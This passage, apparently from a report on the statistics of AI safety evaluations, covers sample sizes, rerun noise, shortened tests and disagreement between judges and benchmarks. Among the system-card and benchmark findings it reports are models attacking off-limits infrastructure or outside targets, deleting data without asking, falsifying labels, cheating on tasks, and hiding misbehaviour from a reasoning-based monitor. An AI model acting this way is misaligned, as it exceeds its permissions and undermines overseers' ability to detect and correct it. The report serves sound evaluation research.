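If each model answers its own set of prompts, the number of prompts per model needed to detect a halved harm rate 80% of the time is roughly 47 divided by the original rate. That is about 4,700 prompts at a harm rate of 1% and 47,000 at 0.1%. In both cases the two models together would produce about 70 harmful responses, and this number determines the power.

Existing safety tests are much smaller. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the power of eight test suites to detect a drop in harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. Two of the most cited suites, HarmBench (400 prompts) and AdvBench (520), had 18.7% and 22.6%. These figures are consistent with a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. With a two-sided test, SafetyBench's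 power would be about 47%. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,700 prompts per model with a one-sided test, or 4,670 with a two-sided test.

The 1% harm rate is an assumption, and the suites differ in this calculation only in their number of prompts. Two of them do not measure harmful responses. The 250 XSTest prompts are safe requests that check for needless refusals, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Kaur includes them because developers cite all eight suites to support the same kind of claim. The result also depends heavily on the harm rate. At 8%, half of the suites have enough power to detect a halving of that rate.

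Kaur's calculation does not pair the two models' results on each prompt. If both models answer the same prompts and the safer one fails only where the other also fails, about 1,600 prompts are enough for a two-sided test. If only half of the safer model's failures are shared, the test needs about 3,100. Developers could therefore make more precise comparisons with the prompts they already have by publishing which ones each model failed.

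### What a clean result shows

A model with harm rate $p$ gives no harmful responses to $n$ independent prompts with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest harm rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no harmful responses, which is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a model gives no harmful responses to AdvBench's 520 prompts, the upper bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. For 2,100 prompts, it is 0.14%.

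Putting an upper limit on one model's harm rate takes far fewer prompts than comparing two models. A run of 299 prompts with no harmful responses rules out a harm rate of 1%, whereas distinguishing 1% from 0.5% takes thousands of prompts. Ruling out a lower rate takes more prompts. A model that responds harmfully to one prompt in a thousand has a 59% chance of giving no harmful responses on AdvBench, and ruling out that rate would take 2,995 prompts without a harmful response.

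Having no failures in a test does not by itself show that a model is safer than one with a few. When both models are given the same prompts, the other model usually needs at least six failures for the difference to be statistically significant in an exact paired test, whether there are 400 prompts or 40,000.

Kaur also calculates how strongly a run with no harmful responses favours one harm rate over another twice as high. On 520 prompts, such a run favours 0.5% over 1% by about 14 to 1, but 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1. A run with one harmful response would favour 0.1% over 0.05% by about 1.5 to 1, so neither result is much help in telling the two lower rates apart. At the higher pair of rates, a run with one harmful response still favours 0.5% by about 7 to 1, because a model with a 1% rate would produce about five on average.

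Red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, can get more evidence from fewer trials. Kaur gives the example of an attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, that result favours "safe" by 9 to 1. Getting equally strong evidence from a fixed set of prompts, on which unsafe models fail 0.1% of the time and safe ones 0.05%, would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure. But if the campaign succeeded against 85% of safe models instead of 10%, its failure would favour "safe" by only 1.5 to 1. A campaign counts as one trial even if an expert sends a hundred messages, because the expert adapts each message to the last reply.

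An upper bound also applies only to the kind of situation the evaluators tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, describes a test with very hard hacking problems and a tempting shortcut through off-limits infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, attacked that infrastructure 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. But in a different simulation, run by the UK AI Security Institute, internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

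### Prompts that are variants of one another

All these figures assume that the prompts are independent, but test makers often write many variants of a few templates. Kaur applies the design effect to this case and finds that, with 25 variants per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, the variance grows by a factor of 3.4. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then give about as much precision as 150 independent ones.

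Clustering also makes an unsafe model more likely to get a clean result. Suppose a model's overall harm rate is 1%, but some templates elicit harm much more often than others. A test with only 20 templates may include none of the effective ones. On 500 independent prompts, this model would have a clean run 0.7% of the time. If the 500 prompts were 25 variants each of 20 templates, with the same correlation of 0.1, it would have a clean run about 8% of the time under a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own harm rate.

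In the model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Treating the prompts as independent, Kaur gets a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the harm rate per response, which is closer to what a user would experience.

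### Refusals that change from run to run

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often a model's response to the same harmful request changed between runs. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench under 20 settings (four temperatures with five random seeds each). A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 runs.

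Some of those changes were only between refusal and partial help. With two labels instead of three, the average share of prompts that changed fell from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial help counted as harmful, and to 11.4% if it counted as safe. At temperature 0, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label between seeds, compared with 13% to 24% at temperature 1. A few of the changes came from the judge, which sometimes gave different labels to identical responses.

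These percentages are higher than a comparison of two runs would give, because a prompt counts as changed even if only one of its 20 responses differs from the rest. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label from a single run matched the most common label 92.5% of the time.

The overall harm rate can stay almost the same between runs even when many individual prompts switch between safe and harmful responses. Suppose 219 of the 876 prompts (a quarter) each had a 50% chance of a harmful response, and the rest always gave the same result. Each run would produce about 110 harmful responses from those 219 prompts, with a standard deviation of 7.4. The standard deviation of the overall harm rate would be only 0.84 percentage points, because most changes from safe to harmful are offset by changes in the other direction. If the chance were 10% instead of 50%, it would be about 0.5 points.

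Half a percentage point is negligible for a model that complies with a fifth of harmful requests, but not for one that complies with 1%. The latter would give about nine harmful responses to 876 prompts. If these came from many prompts that each produce a harmful response only occasionally, the count would typically vary by three, or about a third, from run to run.

The mix of prompts in a test affects how much its results vary between reruns. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found that 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed on a label, while none of the 15 self-harm prompts were unstable. Two safety tests of the same size can therefore have very different answer noise if one contains more copyright requests.

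Larsen recommends running each prompt at least three times, and more at high temperatures, so that the most common label is reliable. That label is useful for classifying individual prompts, but it counts a prompt as safe even if 9 of 20 responses are harmful, and an attacker can ask again. Among the prompts that drew at least one fully compliant response from a model, the median expected number of tries to get one was two. An average over all responses would include the harmful responses that the most common label leaves out.

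### Shortened safety tests

Running thousands of prompts is expensive, so some researchers have looked for short tests that rank models the way the full ones do. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, used a method from educational testing. Item response theory gives each model $m$ an ability $\theta_m$ and each prompt $j$ a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. The probability of a safe response is

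$$P_{mj} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_m - b_j)}}$$

An adaptive test estimates the model's ability after each response and picks the prompt that maximises $a_j^2 P_{mj}(1-P_{mj})$. This favours prompts with high discrimination that the model is about equally likely to pass or fail. Spagliardi and colleagues fitted the formula to existing results for six benchmarks, repeatedly holding out ten models. They then counted how many prompts it took for the ranking of those ten to reach a Spearman correlation of at least 0.90 with the full benchmark's ranking.

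| Benchmark | Prompts in full | Prompts needed | Correlation with as many random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.97 |

The method worked best on AIR-Bench, where a few prompts separate the models far better than the rest. On HarmBench, random prompts did just as well, and on SafetyBench they did better, reaching 0.90 with about 556 prompts.

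A short test with a correlation of 0.90 can still rank similar models in the wrong order. If it swapped first place with second, third with fourth, and so on down a list of ten models, the correlation would still be 0.94. Short tests can therefore sort models into safer and less safe groups, but they may not reliably show a developer whether a new version is safer than the last, because the two versions usually rank close together.

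Short tests also give little information about the harm rate itself. Even six randomly chosen prompts with no harmful responses would be compatible with a harm rate as high as 39%. Spagliardi and colleagues first discarded prompts on which the existing models hardly differed, to build fixed short tests that work for any model. The discarded prompts include ones that every model had handled safely, so the short tests would miss a new model's failures on them.

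Item response theory can appear to separate models with nearly perfect scores. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models gave safe responses to more than 95% of prompts, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Some of those differences are real, since on 1,000 prompts a model that scores 95.7% fails 43 times and one that scores 99.9% fails once. But a model that scores 99.7% fails only three times, so its difference from the 99.9% model could be luck, and putting the scores on a wider scale does not make that less likely.

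### Gaps in current system cards

AI developers publish system cards with the safety results for new models, usually next to those of the previous model. Readers need the number of failures and the number of items to check whether a gap between models exceeds item noise. Kaur looked at nine such disclosures and found only one result with exact figures for both.

The GPT-6 Astra card has enough information to check several comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol:

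| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious misbehaviour in coding tasks | 34 of 54,218 | 73 of 54,218 | 3.8 |
| Milder misbehaviour in the same tasks | 13.62% | 19.46% | 26 |
| Hidden malicious instructions (1,810 attacks, up to 15 attempts) | 8.5% | 27.0% | 15 |
| Falsified data labels | 17 of 10,000 runs | 36 of 100 runs | 7.5 |
| Misaligned outcomes in office tasks | 3.0% | 8.0% | no task count |

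OpenAI replayed its staff's past coding tasks with both models, and a monitor flagged misbehaviour. Serious cases are those a user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The gap between the models is 3.8 standard errors if no task drew a serious flag from both, and larger if any did. The 53% reduction has a 95% interval of about 30% to 69%. Correlation between related tasks could widen that interval, but it would have to multiply the variance by 3.7 before the gap stopped being significant.

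The gap therefore exceeds item noise, but differences in behaviour may not explain all of it. The monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found in other tests that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour in that reasoning. Astra also showed signs of knowing it was being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

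The gap for hidden instructions is also too large for item noise to explain. It would remain significant even if the 1,810 attacks were so similar that they were equivalent to only about 30 independent ones. In contrast, all the runs behind Apollo Research's label-falsification result used one simulated research task, so the 7.5 standard errors account only for answer noise. Nobody can calculate from a single task how much the gap would change on others.

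The card doesn't say how many tasks were in the office tests, in which the models used email, browsers and other workplace software. If the tasks were independent, the gap between 3.0% and 8.0% would be significant with at least about 160 tasks per model. Some rarer outcomes would need many more. Without the policy that tells models when to ask for confirmation, Sol circumvented restrictions in 0.4% of cases and Astra in 0.0%. That gap would be significant only if Sol had failed at least six times, which at 0.4% means about 1,500 tasks.

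Several of OpenAI's tests also favour newer models because of how the prompts were chosen, and calculating item noise can't correct for that. OpenAI built its main set of challenging conversations around cases that existing models handled poorly, and the prompts in its fixed jailbreak test come from attackers who were told to break past GPT models. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 2% of all possible prompts, but not the same ones. On a test made only of the old model's failures, the new model would look far safer. OpenAI acknowledges that older models should be expected to score lower on the jailbreak test.

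OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) tests for changes in the rates of very rare harms by replaying ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and comparing how often each broke OpenAI's content policies. Only two changes were significant: disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and disallowed mental health responses fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories. With ten categories, this threshold would produce one significant result on average even if nothing had changed, so both findings are weak evidence.

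The other categories may have changed too. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated harassment rate was 8.6 per 100,000 responses, so a replay of 100,000 responses per model would find about nine violations, roughly as many as model G had in the 400-prompt example. If one model's true rate were twice the other's, such a replay would miss the difference about half the time. The card also describes small regressions on image tests as "not statistically significant", but this does not show that the models are equally safe.

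The same caution applies to claims that two models are similar. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's summary of the card for its November models says they perform similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. An unpaired comparison with 500 prompts per model would miss an increase in harm rate from 1% to 2% about three times out of four.

System cards rarely compare models from different developers, but some outside testers do. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that a single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons succeeds 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% against GPT-6.2 Astra. The summary omits the number of attacks, but the gap would exceed item noise if each model had faced at least about 140 independent attacks.

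Gray Swan reports using 25 scenarios to test how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. The standard error of that rate from item noise would be 5.4 points if all the cheating came from two scenarios, and close to zero if it were spread evenly over all 25.

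## How safety rankings change with the judge, the prompts and the benchmark

A harm rate depends on what the judge counts as harmful, so two safety tests can rank models differently even with the same prompts and responses. Evaluators often treat the judge, its instructions and the list of prompts as interchangeable. Several studies swapped these components, or the whole benchmark, and compared the resulting model rankings.

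### Rewording the judge's instructions

Zhang collected one response from each of six models to each of HarmBench's 400 prompts, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade every response under 12 versions of the grading instructions. Every version defined harm as specific information that someone could use to carry out the harmful act. In half of the versions, the judge had to check each claim separately, and in the other half it gave a single overall verdict. Half of the versions also told the judge that it was a safety expert. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings that were meant to be equivalent.

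The supposedly equivalent wordings changed harm rates more than the deliberate differences did. Switching between them moved one model's harm rate by up to 20.1 points, while checking claims separately or adding the expert persona changed the average rate by 3 points or less. The responses stayed the same throughout, so neither item noise nor noise in the tested models' answers can explain these shifts.

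Most of the variation came from copyright requests, which make up a quarter of HarmBench. Their harm rate varied by 39.6 points across the 12 versions, while no other category's rate varied by more than 5.4. By these figures, copyright requests could change a model's overall rate by about 10 points, and all the other categories together could change it by less than 3. Larsen also found that copyright requests were the least stable from run to run.

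A strict wording raised most models' harm rates together, so the order of the models changed much less than the rates did. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all 12 versions, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest, with one tie. Only two of the 15 pairs changed places: Sonnet with GLM-5, and Sonnet with Kimi K2.5. But the order is only this stable when all the rates come from the same version of the instructions. DeepSeek V3's rate was 13.3% under the most lenient version, and GLM-5's was 26.6% under a strict one. If those two figures appeared in different papers, a reader comparing them would wrongly conclude that GLM-5 was the more harmful model.

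Zhang also resampled the 400 prompts 1,000 times and counted a pair as reversed if any two of the 12 versions gave it different orders, so a pair can count as reversed even if 11 versions give the same order. Four pairs reversed in more than half of the resamples, although the paper's summary lists three. In two of them, GPT-4.1 tied with the other model under a single version (Kimi K2.5 under one, MiniMax M2 under another) and kept the same order under the rest. These two pairs reversed in 56% and 52% of resamples, as much because of item noise as because of the wording, since resampling breaks a tie in either direction about equally often.

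The judge's instructions had a real effect on the pair that reversed most often, GLM-5 and Sonnet. GLM-5's harm rate averaged 3.8 points higher than Sonnet's when the judge checked claims separately, but the two models' average rates were practically equal when it gave one overall verdict. Sonnet was also grading its own responses here, which could have affected its ranking.

### Changing the judge model

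In a second experiment, Zhang divided the 12 versions among three judge models. The average Kendall's tau between rankings fell from 0.89 to 0.74, so on average about two of the 15 pairs changed order between two rankings, up from about one.

GLM-5 was a more lenient judge than Sonnet on the same wordings, with an average harm rate of 14.2% compared with about 17% for Sonnet. GLM-5 still had the highest average of the three judges, above Sonnet's 7.9% and MiniMax M2's 8.6%, because it used only the third wording of each combination, which had also been the strictest in the first experiment.

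When one judge grades every model, its general strictness largely cancels out of the comparison, but errors that vary between models don't. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with more than 6,000 human labels and found that their accuracy depended on which model had written the response.

### Crossing prompts with scorers

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied five safety benchmarks that base their harm categories on AI companies' usage policies. Each benchmark supplied a set of prompts and a scorer, which consists of a judge, a rating scale and a threshold for harm. They ran 13 open models on every set of prompts and graded the responses with every scorer, which made 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer.

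The choice of scorer could greatly change the measured harm rate. On prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, the average harm rate was 97% with the benchmark's own scorer, which counts almost any answer as harmful, and 12% with the JailbreakBench scorer, which requires specific harmful details.

Across the 13 models, the median standard deviation in harm rates was 15.5 points when the scorer changed and 9.9 points when the prompts changed. All five scorers graded the same responses, so item noise and answer noise contributed only to the second figure. Changing the scorer still had the larger effect, but for only eight of the models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the result suggestive.

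The rankings exclude the ForbiddenQuestions scorer because it barely separated the models. In the remaining 20 combinations, Gemma-2-9B-IT was always among the three safest models. Two "abliterated" models, whose makers had removed their tendency to refuse, were always among the four least safe. The middle of the ranking was much less stable, and one model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine places, with a standard deviation of 2.6 places. The standard deviation is the better guide, because the range across 20 rankings is usually almost four times as large.

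Scorers also differ in how they treat responses that are neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful. Some benchmarks give a safe response 1 point, an ambiguous one 0.5 and a harmful one 0. Suppose one model gives 40% safe and 60% ambiguous responses, while another gives 65% safe and 35% harmful ones. With this scoring, the first model leads 70% to 65%. If ambiguous responses count as failures, it trails 40% to 65%. If the evaluator drops them, it leads 100% to 65%.

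Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) found in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* that this choice substantially changed the ranking of 26 small language models, even though their responses stayed the same. Small models often produce irrelevant or garbled text. A judge can't call such text harmful, but it doesn't show that the model would refuse a request it understood.

### How much disagreement noise can cause

The noise in each test limits how closely two benchmarks can agree. A test's reliability, $R$, is the share of the variance in the models' scores that comes from real differences between the models. It is also the correlation to expect between their scores on two equivalent splits. For two benchmarks with reliabilities $R_1$ and $R_2$,

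$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation that unlimited items would give.

Suppose the models' true harm rates average 10%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. On 50 prompts, each measured rate has a standard error of about 4.2 points. If those errors are independent, the correlation between two 50-prompt tests of the same behaviour (their reliability) would be $4^2/(4^2+4.2^2)$, or about 0.47. With 400 prompts each, it would be 0.88.

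An evaluator can estimate reliability from a single test by splitting its items at random into two halves and correlating the models' scores on them. Each half is noisier than the full test, so the Spearman–Brown formula adjusts the correlation $h$ between the halves:

$$R = \frac{2h}{1+h}$$

In the 50-prompt example, the halves would have a correlation of 0.31, which the formula converts back to 0.47.

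Noise alone can explain a low correlation between two benchmarks unless the correlation is clearly below $\sqrt{R_1R_2}$, where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the benchmarks' reliabilities. How far below it must be depends on the number of models, because a correlation calculated from a few models is itself uncertain. If the observed correlation is zero, both benchmarks need a reliability of at least about 0.6 to rule out noise at the 5% level with 11 models, or about 0.47 with 18.

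In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study, privacy rankings from different benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.29. Within a single benchmark, the privacy ranking had an average correlation of 0.69 with the rankings for other kinds of harm. If noise in the privacy scores were the main reason for the 0.29, it would have lowered the 0.69 as well, so the benchmarks probably disagree about what counts as a privacy violation. Political campaigning and hate showed the same pattern, but for fraud the two correlations were similar, at 0.84 and 0.81.

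### Agent benchmarks with unrelated rankings

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models on four tests of AI agents, which act through software tools. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent hide malicious instructions in the material the agent reads, and ODCV-Bench tests whether the agent breaks rules to reach a target. The study used 50 items per model for AgentHarm and InjecAgent, 250 for AgentDojo and about 80 for ODCV-Bench.

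Li and colleagues measured overall agreement between the benchmarks' rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four unrelated rankings. They got 0.10, which corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of −0.2 between benchmarks. They conclude that different benchmarks can give contradictory verdicts on the same models.

Several weaknesses in the data make 0.10 hard to interpret. It covers the 11 models with complete results. Ten of them had no failures on InjecAgent, so one of the four rankings is almost entirely a tie. On AgentHarm, the ten models other than Grok 4.20 all had harm rates between 4% and 20%. With 50 tasks, the reliability among those ten is only about 0.4 if the models fail on unrelated tasks, or about 0.7 if shared task difficulty cancels half of the noise variance.

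AgentDojo's ranking was much more repeatable. The benchmark has separate workspaces, such as banking and travel, and tau between the rankings from four of them ranged from 0.76 to 0.92. Yet AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench ranked 47 of the 60 untied pairs of models in opposite orders. Item noise pulls a correlation towards zero, so it can't by itself explain a strongly negative one. The choice of models could explain it, since the negative correlation is not significant after Holm's correction for six comparisons.

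The AgentDojo scores also need checking. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted every attack on InjecAgent but apparently failed to resist nearly all of those on AgentDojo. Grok 4.20, the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench, was the safest on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues attribute this pattern to capable agents following all instructions, including malicious ones.

A scoring error would produce the same pattern. The study calculated attack success as one minus AgentDojo's security score, which would reverse the ranking if that score already counted successful attacks. The agreement between workspaces can't rule this out, because it would be the same with the scores reversed. If AgentDojo's scores are reversed, the share of untied pairs on which AgentHarm, AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench disagree falls from 61% to 32%.

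*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that agent benchmarks disagree. It reports results for 18 models on AgentHarm, InjecAgent and R-Judge. In R-Judge, a model decides whether records of other agents' actions are safe. The split-half reliabilities were at least 0.96, so two benchmarks that measured the same thing should correlate at about that level. The correlations were 0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, 0.30 between R-Judge and InjecAgent, and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm.

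AgentHarm was this reliable with only 44 tasks because the models' safety scores ranged widely, from 0.24 to 0.89. The ten models in the other study were far more alike. A benchmark's reliability figure therefore applies only to groups of models that vary about as much as the group used to calculate it.

### Too few models

Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm across 18 models. When they initially tested seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off in which models better at recognising harmless records were also more willing to carry out harmful tasks.

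More items would not have prevented this mistake. Two unrelated rankings of seven models have a correlation of at least 0.64, positive or negative, about one time in seven. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, about as many as chance would produce. Even the correlation across all 18 models depends on which developers are included, ranging from −0.22 to 0.39 when one developer at a time is left out.

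The ranking within a single benchmark can also depend on how it summarises the results. R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines precision, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches. If a share $\pi$ of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of $\pi$, so its score is

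$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe would get an F1 of 0.69. This is higher than the F1 of five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised safe records best, with 97% correct, but its F1 was only 0.70.

### One score for overall safety

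One possible remedy for conflicting rankings is to average over several benchmarks. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) estimated how far such an average can be trusted. The study tested six models for social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that split up a task or send it to the model several times. The study scored 60,112 responses.

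The estimate uses generalizability theory, which extends the idea of reliability to tests that vary in several ways at once. The coefficient is

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

$\sigma^2_{\text{model}}$ is the variance in overall safety between models. The error term is the variance left in the averages because models do better on some benchmarks and scaffolds than on others. $G$ is roughly the correlation we would expect between these averages and those from four other benchmarks and four other scaffolds of the same kind.

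Gringras found a $G$ of 0.25. The estimated standard deviation was 2.6 points for the models' overall safety and about 4.5 points for the error. Item noise accounts for little of that error, because each combination of model, benchmark and set-up had about 650 responses. The largest part came from models ranking differently on different benchmarks, which is unsurprising when one benchmark measures social bias and another measures needless refusals.

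The 95% interval for $G$ runs from 0 to 0.88, so the average could be almost useless or very reliable. The interval is wide because the calculation used only the five models with complete data. The estimate rose to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, fell to 0 on the data before exclusions, and was 0.37 with a method that could include the sixth model. The intervals for all three estimates also included zero. The study therefore doesn't support basing a release decision on one average, but it doesn't show that such an average is worthless.

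Individual results were much clearer. The map-reduce scaffold splits a question into parts, gives them to separate copies of the model, and combines their answers. On the sycophancy questions, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4 Maverick's by 18.8. These changes differ by 35.6 points, which is more than nine standard errors with about 650 questions per result.

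The scaffold had also changed the test by usually dropping the multiple-choice options when it split the questions, so the copies answered open-ended questions. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that removing the options raised the average sycophancy score by 19.6 points and the bias score by 4.8. The two formats used different scoring methods, which may account for some of these increases.

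### AILuminate's two prompt sets

AILuminate, run by the industry non-profit MLCommons, is one of the few safety benchmarks with two strictly equivalent splits. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) explains that the benchmark's makers drew a practice set and an official set at random from the same pool of prompts. Each set has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 kinds of hazard. Developers can test their models on the practice set, while MLCommons keeps the official set secret and uses it for grading. MLCommons now publishes results in English and French, with two sets of this size for each language.

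Because the split is random, both sets of prompts come from the same distribution. For a model with a harm rate of 1%, the difference in harm rate between the two sets has a standard error of 0.13 percentage points. If the model did more than about a quarter of a point better on the practice set, its developer had probably tuned it to those prompts. For a single hazard, the difference would have to exceed about 0.9 points to suggest tuning. These thresholds assume independent prompts, and would be higher if the suppliers wrote some prompts as variants of others.

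AILuminate reports grades instead of ranks. It divides a model's harm rate by that of a reference system, which is the less safe of the two best-scoring small open models. A ratio of up to 0.5 earns "Very Good", and one between 0.5 and 1.5 earns "Good". "Excellent" requires a harm rate of at most 0.1%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several leading models received "Very Good" or "Good". Broad grades avoid separating models over trivial differences, but models near a boundary can still get different grades by chance.

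Ghosh and colleagues list three main sources of uncertainty: the choice of prompts, randomness in the responses, and errors by the evaluator, a group of AI models that judges the responses. They consider evaluator error the largest, and warn that a model's error band can span several grades. This fits Messing's finding that the choice of judge accounted for much of the variance in grades on AILuminate responses. MLCommons designed the evaluator to miss as few harmful responses as possible, so it wrongly flags many safe ones.

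According to Ghosh and colleagues, dividing by the reference system's rate largely offsets this bias, because the evaluator also flags too many of the reference's responses. That works only if the bias multiplies both rates by the same factor. Suppose the evaluator flags every harmful response and 2% of safe ones. If the true harm rates are 0.5% for the model and 2% for the reference, the measured rates are about 2.5% and 4%. The ratio rises from 0.25 to 0.63, which lowers the model's grade from "Very Good" to "Good", though it still ranks ahead of the reference.

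### How often the order changed

The table converts each tau for Zhang's results and the AgentDojo workspaces into the share of pairs that changed order, $(1-\tau)/2$, ignoring ties. The shares for Wang and colleagues are approximate conversions from Spearman correlations.

| Study | Part swapped | Models | Items | Pairs that changed order | Likelier cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Judge's wording | 6 | 400 | 5% | Change of meaning, plus noise in close pairs |
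| Zhang | Judge model and wording | 6 | 400 | 13% | Change of meaning |
| Khan and Hadfield-Menell | Prompts and scorer | 13 | Five prompt sets | No share given; one model moved across nine places | Change of meaning, plus some noise |
| Li and colleagues | AgentDojo workspace | Up to 12 | 50 each | 4–12% | Noise |
| Li and colleagues | Benchmark (without InjecAgent) | 11–12 | 50–250 | 39–78% | Unclear, since one score may be reversed |
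| Wang and colleagues | Benchmark | 18–21 | 44–570 | About 40–60% | Change of meaning |
| Gringras | Benchmark and scaffold | 5 | About 2,600 | No share given; reliability of 0.25 | Change of meaning, but too few models to be sure |

Most of these changes in ranking involve models with similar scores. Large gaps nearly always survive a change of judge, prompts or test within one kind of benchmark. In Zhang's first experiment, no two models whose average harm rates differed by more than four points changed places. Someone choosing between Gemma-2-9B-IT and either of the two abliterated models at the unsafe end would have made the same choice with any of the 20 combinations of prompts and scorers. Different tests of the same behaviour can also agree. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate test of harmful compliance,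 although the 95% interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97.

Safety rankings can change between benchmarks that measure different behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B had the best safety score of the 18 models on AgentHarm, at 0.89, compared with 0.77 for o3-mini. On R-Judge, it recognised only 4% of the safe records as safe, while o3-mini recognised 97%. AgentHarm counts a harmful task as safely handled if the agent tries to carry it out and fails, so a weak model can score well without refusing.

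## What evaluators should do

A comparison between two models can mislead because of the items drawn, the answers the models happened to give, the way the judge graded them, or earlier use of the same test. No single step addresses all four problems, so the table lists the steps the evidence supports, in the order an evaluator would take them.

| Step | Source of error | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
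| 1. State the claim and the smallest gap that matters | Choosing a claim to fit the results | Agreeing on the gap |
| 2. Calculate how many items the claim needs | Item noise | Four times the items for half the gap |
| 3. Fix the analysis | Trying several analyses and keeping one | Less freedom later |
| 4. Set aside a hidden split at random | Adaptivity gap | Fewer items for development |
| 5. Give every model the same items, judge and set-up | Differences in difficulty and strictness | Rerunning older models |
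| 6. Repeat answers | Answer noise | One more run per repeat |
| 7. Compare a model with itself | Underestimated noise, faulty software | One more run |
| 8. Grade responses with a second judge | Judge errors | More grading, expensive if people do it |
| 9. Report paired gaps with intervals, allowing for related items and multiple comparisons | Item noise, chance findings | Wider intervals |
| 10. Publish item-level results | Errors that only outsiders would notice | Some risk of leaks |

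### Before the run

"Model K is as safe as model J" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify the set-up, the population of items or the smallest gap that matters. A testable version is "With reasoning switched on, K's harm rate on direct requests for dangerous help is within one percentage point of J's". Evaluators can then use the formula in "How much a comparison moves when the questions are redrawn" to calculate how many items that gap requires.

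Most public tests of model safety are too small to support such a precise claim. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that the usual tests have 100 to 500 harmful prompts and that researchers often use only some of them, in one case 40. Beyer and colleagues accept that small samples are useful for trying out ideas. They propose that each new test come with a small, fixed development split for that purpose, and that researchers run the full set before making headline claims.

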